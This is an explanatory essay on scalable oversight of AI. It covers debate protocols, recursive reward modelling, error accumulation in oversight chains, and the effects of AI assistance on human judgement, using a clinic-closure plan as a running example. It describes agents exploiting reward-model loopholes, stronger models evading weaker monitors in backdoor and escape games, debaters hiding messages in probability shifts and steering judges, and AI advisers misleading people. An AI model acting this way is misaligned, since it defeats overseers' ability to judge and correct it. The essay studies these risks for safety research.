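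Secondly, the research outputs share assumptions that people may not have noticed. Ten papers might all rely on one theory of what drives an AI agent's behaviour, and if that theory were false, none of them would support its conclusions. The agents that write the papers share training data and often weights (the numbers set by training), and the papers' human reviewers share biases. Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal the connection. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

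The last premise concerns how judgements of the parts are combined into a judgement of the whole. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is right. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and nobody can calculate the overall probability from them without working out how they are connected. Existing protocols have no satisfactory way to do this. The uncertainty estimate in every paper can therefore be right while the overall assessment is far too confident, as with the ten road tests.

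In most fields, later results expose such mistakes, but a developer that trusts a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous model before those results arrive. The director is in a better position because she can watch what happens to patients and change course, although reopening a clinic may be slow and expensive.

The argument shows that assessments could fail in this way, but not how often they would. Discounting each result separately is not enough to prevent false confidence. A reader who cuts the factor for each road test from 3 to 1.5 still multiplies the odds by 58 after ten tests, when the right figure is 5. This weakens the possible reply that people will discount research they know to be unreliable, so that the research wastes work rather than creating false confidence.

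Bowkis and colleagues consider splitting useful when each part is easier to judge than the whole, and they regard it as an open question how often safety research meets this condition. The condition looks too weak for verdicts that need every part to be right. Suppose the director would judge a whole plan correctly 70% of the time and each of nine parts correctly 95% of the time. Each part is much easier to judge than the whole, but if the errors are independent, the split verdict is right only 63% of the time. She would have to judge each part correctly more than 96% of the time for the split verdict to be more accurate than judging the plan whole.

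They also propose several lines of research:

- People who assess the safety of other technologies already map which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, using diagrams called Bayesian belief networks. AI researchers could borrow the technique.
- An agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people would have time to check. A second agent would test the condensed version by trying to predict the original conclusions from it.
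- Researchers could measure how well agents predict events that are correlated with one another.
- New oversight protocols could be tried on non-experts, using questions that experts can answer.
- One team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them.

Condensing the research would make a shared assumption easier to spot because there would be less to read. But a condensed version that predicts the original conclusions perfectly will normally contain whatever assumption produced them. Having an agent pick out the most important papers would also reduce the reading, though Bowkis and colleagues point out that everything then depends on which papers the agent picks.

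Some automated research avoids the problem by choosing tasks that are easier to supervise. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic had AI agents work on failures such as deception and sycophancy, partly because public benchmarks exist for many of them. They contrasted this work with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight.

### Choosing the plan with the highest score

So far the helpers have judged a single plan. If they judge many plans and the director picks the one they rate highest, a low error rate offers much less protection against choosing a bad plan.

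Suppose a model drafts 1,000 versions of the clinic plan and helpers score them all. They score 990 correctly. The other ten drafts cut maintenance, which nobody checks, and spend the money on things that earn points, so they get the ten highest scores. If the director chooses the plan with the highest score, she is certain to get a bad one, even though 99% of the scores were right. If she had chosen at random, the risk would have been 1%.

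Generating more drafts makes a bad one more likely to win, even if the helpers' accuracy stays the same. If 1% of drafts exploit the gap and any such draft outscores the rest, a bad draft wins about 10% of the time with ten drafts, 63% with 100, and almost always with 1,000.

Training on the helpers' verdicts has a similar effect. Suppose a model's early plans contain 100 flaws, of which reviewers can see 90. Training removes the 90 they mark down and leaves the other ten. The reviewers used to catch 90% of the flaws and now catch none, though they are as careful as before. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that remain in AI research trained for human approval to be mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

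Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting human feedback throughout training so that people can correct a loophole when the agent starts to use it, which works if people can recognise the loophole.

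Having more helpers of the same kind rescore the 1,000 drafts would not help the director, because they would leave out maintenance too. She could instead test the winning plan on something that wasn't used in the scoring, or compare the top ten plans to see what they have in common. An unusually small maintenance budget in all ten would be easy to notice. Picking a plan at random from the best 100 would also reduce the risk of a bad one from certainty to 10%, though its score would be somewhat lower.

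### The hope of a proof by induction

Recursive reward modelling repeats this process over many generations, with each agent helping people judge the next. Leike and colleagues hoped that a form of mathematical induction might show that every agent in the series is aligned, meaning that it does what its user intends. Induction proves a statement for every positive whole number by showing that it is true of 1 and that, whenever it is true of one number, it is true of the next. Similarly, if the first agent is aligned, and an aligned agent always enables people to train an aligned successor, then all the agents are aligned. Leike and colleagues make this argument conditional on showing that errors accumulate only up to some bound.

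The starting point seems fairly secure when the first agent's task is clearly defined, because a person can check the work. It is less secure when the task is loosely defined and people judge it in systematically flawed ways, because the first agent would learn those flaws.

The step from one agent to the next is harder to establish, because alignment is a matter of degree. Suppose each generation adds 1 percentage point of new error and passes on a fraction c of the error it inherited. If c is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2%. If c is 1, it reaches 10% after ten generations and keeps growing steadily. If c is 1.2, it reaches 26% after ten generations and grows faster with each generation. The proof works only if c is below 1, so each generation has to correct part of the error it inherits.

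Leike and colleagues suggest using groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes and counteract them. Groups help only to the extent that their members make different mistakes, which is less likely if all the agents are copies of one model, as the same paper suggests they might be.

The proof by induction needs a bound on the worst errors that the next agent can exploit, and even a low bound on the average error would not be enough. The next agent trains against the judgements of its predecessors' users, and training tends to find the cases in which those judgements are wrong. If 2% of the judgements are wrong and the agent can find them, its behaviour may depend mostly on that 2%. Nobody has shown how to obtain a bound on these worst errors.

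A loosely related result about training data is more encouraging. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a theorem by Gerstgrasser and colleagues about models that learn from the output of earlier models. In a simple statistical setting, the error grows steadily if each generation's data replace the old data, but stays bounded if the old data remain in use. By analogy, developers might keep the original human judgements in every round of training. But the paper adds that the bound doesn't help if an earlier stage of the process has already discarded a variable that matters. An evaluation that never included maintenance would have the same problem.

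### What measurements of error growth have found

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how well oversight works in a chain where each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. They had weaker models, called Guards, play four games against stronger models, called Houdinis, that tried to defeat oversight. They rated the players using Elo, a chess rating system in which the difference between two scores predicts each player's chance of winning. A player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

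They then fitted lines showing how skill at each game rose with a model's general ability, and used these to calculate how often whole chains succeed. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Using more, shorter steps makes each one easier but adds more chances to fail. Suppose a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini 91% of the time, and both improve at the game at the same rate as their general ability. If the Houdini is 400 points more capable, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together, and three steps succeed 56% of the time together. If equally capable players are evenly matched, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Adding steps therefore helps only if the overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent.

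The table gives the calculated success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The Guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

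The rate for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing. All the rates fall as the gap gets larger.

Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the figures for a whole chain from those results. They note that in reality one step may depend on another in ways that increase or reduce the errors. They also prompted the Houdinis to try to win, so the results are more relevant to overseeing a deceptive AI than to catching honest mistakes, which are the director's main worry with her helpers.

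In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured unintended errors over a real sequence of tasks. They gave 19 models documents from 52 fields, such as accounting and crystallography, and asked them to make an edit and then reverse it. A model might split a ledger into one file for each type of expense, then merge the files again. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference was an error. After ten pairs of edits, or 20 tasks, the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

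Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, preserved 96.8% after the first pair and 80.9% after the tenth. Losing the same proportion each time would have left 72%, so the damage grew more slowly than it would through simple compounding. One plausible reason is that some documents are much more fragile than others and suffer most of their damage early. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code without loss, but models did worse on ordinary prose and specialised formats such as musical notation.

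Nobody checked the documents between tasks, so the experiment shows what happens to uncorrected errors. It tested editing rather than judging, but a helper that revises a summary of the clinic plan 20 times does much the same work. A short trial would not reveal how well the helper does this. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were almost equal after two tasks, having preserved 91.5% and 91.1% of the documents, but after 20 tasks they had preserved 48.3% and 64.1%. The director would have to run her own chain of helpers at its full length to find out how it behaves, preferably on an old plan whose results she already knows.

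## Letting opposing models choose which part the human judges

A long chain of helpers can go wrong because nobody checks most of its steps. The director can't check them all, but she could let a model arguing against the plan choose which one she checks. In debate, one model defends a claim, another attacks the part that looks weakest, and the dispute narrows until a person can settle it.

### Following one claim down to a page

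Suppose the plan claims to save 4 million a year after the costs of the mobile unit. The defending model supports this with three subclaims: the clinics now cost 5.2 million a year, the unit will cost 1.2 million, and the closures will cause no other costs. The opponent disputes the 1.2 million. The defender splits it into 700,000 for staff, 300,000 for the vehicle and 200,000 for repairs, and the opponent disputes the staff costs. The defender replies that the unit needs 14 people at 50,000 each, and the opponent replies that the rota on page 412 lists 18. The director then opens page 412 and counts the people on the rota.

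If she finds 18 posts, staff will cost 900,000, the saving is 3.8 million, and the claim is false. She has read one page out of 600. She could ignore the other subclaims because the opponent, which wins only if she rejects the claim, chose not to dispute them. (Whether 3.8 million would still justify the plan is a separate question, which this debate has not touched.)

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from software. A dispute over a large change to a program narrows to one function, then to one step inside it, and finally to which version of a library the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

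The director can rely on this kind of result if three premises hold:

- A false claim always rests on at least one false subclaim, at every level of the argument.
- The opponent can find a false subclaim.
- The director judges the final point correctly.

An honest opponent can then defeat any false claim, so a defender that trains to win has a reason to make only true ones.

The first premise holds if the subclaims together guarantee the claim. In the example, that guarantee depends largely on the subclaim "the closures will cause no other costs". Without it, the defender could get every figure right and still leave out redundancy pay. But a subclaim that covers everything else is hard for the opponent to search for errors.

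The main theorem of the original 2018 debate proposal assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent can always find the flaw. Real models have limits, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest defender can split an easy question into parts so hard that neither model can identify the false one, even though both can infer that there is one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments.

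The standard example is a very large number x that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but it doesn't find the factors, and for large enough numbers nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. A dishonest defender claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of the ten subclaims is false. The opponent can work this out but can't identify the false subclaim, so it has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, the defender wins.

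Something similar could happen with the clinic plan. Suppose a helper forecasts that only 120 of the 2,000 patients would stop coming, and gives a reason why each of the other 1,880 would continue. The opponent has evidence from other districts that about 200 usually stop, so about 80 of these predictions are probably wrong. But it can't identify which ones, and any single file the director opens will probably look convincing.

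One earlier solution required the defender to write out the whole argument in advance, in enough detail for a person to judge any step. An efficient honest debater can then always win. For a large program, however, the defender would have to write documentation that answers every plausible criticism of every part of the code, and debate was attractive mainly because it avoided this work.

### Giving the opponent an easier job

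Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead let the opponent express doubt without locating the flaw. In their protocol, which they first published in June 2025, the defender is called the prover and the opponent the estimator. It works as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The prover earns a small reward if the estimator tends to agree with it.
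2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the claim. If it has moved in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the size of the move. If it has moved the other way, the prover loses that amount. The estimator's score is always the opposite of the prover's.
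4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 begin again with that subclaim in place of the claim.
5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining point, and the human's answer replaces the estimator's new probability.

For example, suppose the estimator first gives the staff costs a 90% chance of being right, but its probabilities for the details imply only 60%. A prover that had called the 90% too high gains 0.3.

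The large number example shows why obfuscation no longer helps the prover. The estimator assigns each of the ten ranges an equal chance of being the only one that contains a factor. Each subclaim therefore has a 90% chance of being true, even though the claim that x is prime has no chance. The prover can pick any range and claim that 90% is too low, but it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, so on average it gains nothing. In the clinic example, the estimator could give each of the 1,880 predictions about a 4% chance of being wrong, which brings the expected number of lost patients back to 200 without identifying which patients they are.

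### Arguments that survive small errors

A dishonest estimator could use its new freedom to defeat an honest prover's good argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each is wrong with probability ε, the expected number of errors is 66ε, so the chance of 17 or more is at most 66ε/17, or about 4ε, and the argument has a ρ of about 4. If only 50 studies support the claim, one error is enough to overturn the majority, and ρ is 50. A budget that is right only if all nine of its lines are right has a ρ of 9.

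Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, a prover that has a stable argument and knows the right answer to every subclaim can secure a positive average score by telling the truth, whatever the estimator does. Second, there is an estimator that keeps a dishonest prover's average score low, even if the prover's argument is unstable or obfuscated. Only the first result requires stability, so the protocol rejects true claims that the prover can support only with fragile arguments. The available rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an estimator that lies early loses more when it is eventually caught.

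The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, which three additional authors found and corrected. The July 2026 version still has limits. Its results hold on average over many questions, so they support using debate to train a model more than they support trusting any particular verdict. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, because the construction uses the right answers at each step. The bound on the estimator's extra work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

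### A simpler protocol and a limit

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) removed some of these limits in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their protocol, the defender splits the claim into parts and states an answer to each. The opponent then calculates ρ, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the parts. If ρ is above an agreed threshold, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend only on the structure of the argument, and the process repeats until a human judges the last part.

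If the defender says that two-thirds of the studies support a claim and the claim is false, at least a quarter of those studies do not support it. An opponent can therefore pick one of them at random, without working out which subclaim is false, and have at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false one. More generally, the chance is at least 1/ρ at each level, or 1/ρ^d over d levels.

Each debater's best strategy is now to be honest whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. The earlier protocol guaranteed only that some estimator could respond well to a given prover. But the judge may have to answer many more questions under the new protocol. The table shows how many debates, each ending in one human judgement, it would take to catch a false claim with 99% probability if each debate had only the minimum chance of success.

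| Argument | Levels | Debates needed | Judgements needed to check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of 99 studies (ρ = 4) | 1 | 17 | 99 |
| | 3 | 293 | 970,299 |
| All of nine lines (ρ = 9) | 1 | 40 | 9 |
| | 3 | 3,355 | 729 |

The human can judge far fewer parts when many pieces of evidence point the same way. When every part has to be right, random sampling is worse than checking everything. The director could still make just one judgement if the opposing model knew where the flaw was, as it did with the rota.

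Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only put questions to the human and observe the answers. For three levels with a ρ of 4, any such method that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 answers. This holds even if the opponent is honest and helps the judge. Doing better would require knowing something about how human judgement works internally, or exploiting the defender's own limits. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like a program.

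### Honest arguments that steer the judge

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debater that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It has several honest ways to prove this, and it picks the evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody had debated.

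In a mathematical version of debate, the debater reports a long series of probabilities and shifts each one slightly to convey a hidden message. Shifts below a certain size hardly change the debater's chance of winning, but the information they convey adds up over the rounds. Letting the opponent challenge a consistent drift over many rounds helps. In one theorem, an honest debater still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that keeps shifting its reports by more than a set amount wins less than 1% of the time. The check gives the judge more work and stops only this way of sending a message.

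In the debate about the 4 million, the defender might choose examples of waste that all come from one of the two clinics. Even if the examples are accurate and the verdict on the saving is correct, the director will already have a worse opinion of that clinic when she later considers keeping one open.

### Experiments with human judges

Two recent studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptical. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments that asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants in both studies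 chose between two answers before and after hearing from the AI.

| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| | Debate, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one, but people who started with the right answer abandoned it 51% of the time when the adviser argued against it. Among participants with mainstream views, debate turned a right answer into a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser.

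The gain in the newer study looks larger, but its participants began below the 50% expected from guessing and ended less than 8 points above it. The debate group finished about 9 points ahead of the adviser group. With roughly 100 people per experiment, that difference could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test does not support this.

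Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. A director who let a model judge the debates to save time could not assume that the results for human judges would carry over.

Neither experiment tested the narrowing that the theorems describe. The judges read or took part in a short debate and then decided the whole claim, so the results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Irving, who helped invent debate, wrote in an online comment that experiments since the original work on obfuscation have been too underpowered to detect the problem. He hopes for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to test for it. Both studies also used questions with documented answers, so neither showed how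 people judge a disputed trade-off.

### What the theorems assume about the judge

The theorems treat human judgement as an oracle that can answer any sufficiently narrow question and is correct by definition. They don't account for the director being tired or misled, or giving a different answer tomorrow.

Occasional random mistakes are the least serious problem, since the human judge can judge a point twice or ask a colleague. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for mistakes in a related setting, where a person questions a single model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. If these rates were 10% and 5%, a false claim would survive one round at most 15% of the time. Three independent rounds would reduce this to about 0.3%, but if the person made the same mistake every time,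 further rounds would help much less.

Systematic mistakes are worse because debaters can learn to use them. A dishonest debater that knows which points the director misjudges can try to steer every dispute towards one of them, even if there are only a few. Choosing the path at random, as in the protocol of Li and colleagues, limits this, but the defender still writes the subclaims. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also cite an experiment in which debaters trained with an AI judge learned to exploit it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error as an open problem.

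If human judges disagree, each of them is a different oracle, and the theorems apply to each separately. The same claim can be true for one judge and false for another. If a board divides the final points among its members, the plan may pass or fail depending on who judges which point. Taking a majority vote on each point does not solve this, since the majority's answers can contradict one another.

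*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments and guarantees that training explores enough possible behaviour. In an interview with Tom Reed, Irving describes the leading AI companies' plans for very capable AI as some version of scalable oversight combined with training a model's character and a lot of monitoring.

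Researchers disagree about whether any such plan is achievable. Irving, now chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, debated this in August 2026 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a record of the debate, Yudkowsky says that aligning superhuman AI is beyond current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving signals strong disagreement. The theorems do not settle the dispute, because they assume good human answers and do not address whether institutions would obtain them.

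### When the last point is a value judgement

A value judgement can serve as the final point, at least formally. The oracle's answer is correct by definition, so "correct" can mean what the director would say, and nobody has to decide whether values are objectively true. The difficulty is narrowing the dispute to that judgement.

A dispute about whether the plan is worthwhile can sometimes narrow to a question the director can answer without rereading the plan. If her values add up as simply as a weighted score requires, that question might be whether sparing the 2,000 patients ten minutes a visit is worth 1 million a year.

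The first premise of debate can fail when values interact. In the village whose clinic and ambulance partly substitute for each other, a defender could truthfully argue that losing either service alone does little harm. An opponent looking for a false subclaim would find none, even though closing both services to save money would be a bad decision.

The opponent can object that the two losses don't simply add up. To judge this objection, the official has to imagine the village without either service, which means considering the whole choice. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify the rule for combining the parts. That seems reasonable for a majority of studies, but people often disagree about the combining rule for a trade-off.

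The stability condition also affects value judgements. If the considerations for and against a plan are almost balanced, a small change in any of them can reverse the verdict, so an argument for either side may be too sensitive to such changes to win. Debate would then leave the closest decisions unresolved for the director, who arguably should make them.

When nothing can outweigh a requirement, ρ depends on whether a debater is defending or opposing the plan. If the director has ten such requirements, a defender needs ten true subclaims to show that the plan meets them all, so ρ is 10. An opponent needs to show only one violation, such as a missing backup for urgent patients, so ρ is 1. Debate is therefore better suited to finding a reason to reject a plan than to establishing that it deserves approval.

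For a trade-off, the judge's answer to the final question may depend on how the debaters led her to it. One honest debate might reach the question through the 18,000 patients who gain six minutes a visit, and another through the 2,000 who lose forty. The theorems assume that she would give the same answer either way. She can test this by having the models argue the case again by the other route. If her answer changes, the question was not narrow enough to judge on its own, and she needs to see both groups together before she decides.

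## What assistance does to the human's own judgement

Two honest debates about the same plan can lead a judge to different verdicts, and simpler kinds of help can influence her too. Suppose the director delegates the factual questions to helpers and reads their answers before reaching the verdict herself. This arrangement relies on her to form her own judgement and to notice when a helper is wrong. Her approval adds little if she mostly repeats what the helpers told her.

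Overreliance means accepting a model's answer when one's own judgement would have been better. Experience reduces it but does not prevent it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so these figures don't show how often radiologists are misled in practice.

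### Opportunity and risk

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues published a much larger test, in which 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions included whether an AI had deceived its user, whether a household robot should carry out a task, and which statements about a culture were true. Three people answered each question alone, and three others answered it with each of two forms of help. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

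Both forms of help adapted methods that Xu and colleagues had tried in May. With candidate answers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. People saw them in random order, without the model's confidence in them. Subtask delegation worked much as before, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash filling in the subtasks it was confident about, but people now also reviewed the final response.

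Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of questions that the human gets right and the model gets wrong, and the risk as the share that the human gets wrong and the model gets right. The table compares Sonnet with people who had no help.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| **Human wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
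| **Total** | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Replacing every model answer with the human one would correct 12.7% of the answers and turn 15.5% from right to wrong, so accuracy would fall from 65.3% to 62.5%. Someone who always chose the right answer when either the model or the human had it would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. In general, perfect choice between two sources beats the more accurate one by the smaller of two shares, the answers that switching would correct and the answers it would make wrong.

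The opportunity would have been larger if humans and the model had made unrelated mistakes. Humans would then have been right on 62.5% of the questions that the model got wrong, or 21.7% of all questions instead of 12.7%. But humans were still more useful partners for Sonnet than Gemini was. On seven of the eight datasets, unassisted people corrected more of Sonnet's errors, although Gemini was more accurate overall.

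Human corrections can raise accuracy by at most the model's error rate, which is 5 points if a helper is right 95% of the time. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose harder tasks, on which a model had scored below 70% in screening.

### How help reduced the number of corrections

People with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The table compares how often the human answer was right for candidate answers with Sonnet and for subtask delegation with Gemini.

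| Questions | Alone | With candidate answers | Alone | With subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Model right | about 76% | about 84% | about 78% | about 89% |
| Model wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Subtask delegation made people more accurate overall. Out of every 1,000 questions, it added about 73 right answers where Gemini was already right and removed about 53 where Gemini was wrong. Someone who already has Gemini's answers gains nothing from the 73 and loses 53 possible corrections, so the best possible score from choosing between the person's answer and Gemini's fell from 76.6% to about 71.4%.

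The same thing happened on a safety task, in which people judged whether a household robot should carry out a detailed plan. Their judgements of unsafe plans were correct 89.7% of the time without assistance, 81.2% with candidate answers, and 84.9% with subtask delegation. Both forms of assistance improved accuracy on the safe plans.

Offering several answers did not make people choose much more carefully. On a dataset about deception, when Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet favoured. In one case, a trading agent had received insider tips and mentioned them in its report to its manager. All three unassisted people correctly said the report was not deceptive, while all three people with candidate answers said it was, though with less confidence on average.

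Subtask delegation often left people little to do. On the questions about culture, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing a finished answer.

Shi and colleagues describe these results as comparisons between conditions, not established causal effects, because their records do not show that people were assigned to the conditions at random. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, so a few careful individuals could have raised that group's score. The helpers could not search the web, though the versions of the models used for comparison could on two datasets. On one of these, a set of facts to look up, human accuracy was 26.3 points lower with candidate answers. Part of that gap may have come from helpers guessing at facts that people could have looked up themselves.

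### When the question is about preferences

One of the eight datasets, Attune, concerned alignment and values. People saw two replies from an AI assistant and chose the better one. An answer counted as correct if it matched the preference of the person who had the original conversation. The table gives the results for the 412 questions in the test half.

| Who answered | Matched the original preference |
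|---|---|
| People alone | 46.1% |
| People with candidate answers | 50.2% |
| People with subtask delegation | 44.7% |
| Sonnet alone | 53.4% |
| Gemini alone | 48.8% |

Guessing would match about 50% of the time, and the margin of error is about 5 points, so the results give little evidence that either people or models could do this task. Earlier parts of the conversations were missing, which may have made the task harder. A person could also prefer the other reply and be counted as wrong.

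Always choosing correctly between Sonnet's answer and an unassisted person's would have reached 70.4% on this dataset, but the large improvement this suggests could consist entirely of lucky guesses that nobody could identify in advance. If two people each toss a coin to answer a question with two options, at least one of them is right 75% of the time.

The dataset includes an example of how help can steer a preference. A user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. The first reply engaged with that concern, and the second opened with general reassurance. Three unassisted people chose the first, as the original user had. Gemini then divided the comparison into subtasks for three other people, and marked the second reply as more empathetic and better overall. All three chose the second. The subtasks looked like steps in an argument, but they mostly restated Gemini's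 preference. Shi and colleagues picked this case from a ranking of the largest effects, so it isn't typical.

Advice doesn't always change people's choices, even when they find it persuasive. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more convincing and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. This may be because people have firmer views about giving away money than about which of two chatbot replies is better. The director's decision may be more like the choice between replies, since she has probably never had to weigh 18,000 short gains against 2,000 long losses.

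### Why confidence was a poor guide

Since people and the models made different mistakes, Shi and colleagues also tried using confidence to decide whose answer to take. They measured the models' confidence in several ways, such as asking the models directly or checking whether five attempts gave the same answer. They tried rules such as taking the more confident side's answer, or using the human's answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold.

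The tests covered 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a way of adjusting it, and a pairing of model and people. Even with the best rule for each configuration, chosen after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the model or the people alone, whichever was more accurate. Some configurations did help, and across all the test questions, the best pairing of Sonnet with unassisted people added 0.9 points to Sonnet's accuracy. Choosing perfectly between them would have added about 12.

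Routing requires confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, where chance would be 50%. Agreement among the three people was higher for the right one 64% of the time. These signals are somewhat informative, but a router has to distinguish two kinds of disagreement, and both sides can be confident in either kind.

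Adjusting the confidence scores to match actual accuracy did not solve this. A model that is right on 70% of questions and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers to replace.

Confident errors were a particular problem on safety tasks. When Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times, a rule that compared confidence kept that answer even if all three people disagreed with it, because ties went to the model. The rule therefore missed 39 human corrections on unsafe robot tasks. One rule never chose the human over Gemini and so missed all 418 available corrections.

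Assistance made routing slightly harder still. People who used subtask delegation corrected fewer errors but reported more confidence, so the router chose their answers more often. Combining their answers with Gemini's was 0.5 points less accurate than combining unassisted answers with Gemini's, though this difference could be due to chance.

*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which humans and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

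### Evidence without a verdict

Routing did work in a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI model judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The model made 50 attempts per sentence, each time searching the web, quoting evidence, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority answer of several people.

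The model's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. It was right on 60.5% of these, while people were right on 71.3%. Using the human answer for these sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy by (280/1,918) × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave people nine forms of help with the difficult sentences. Where the model was right, people who saw all of its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time, up from 71.3% without help. Where the model was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not reduce this overreliance.

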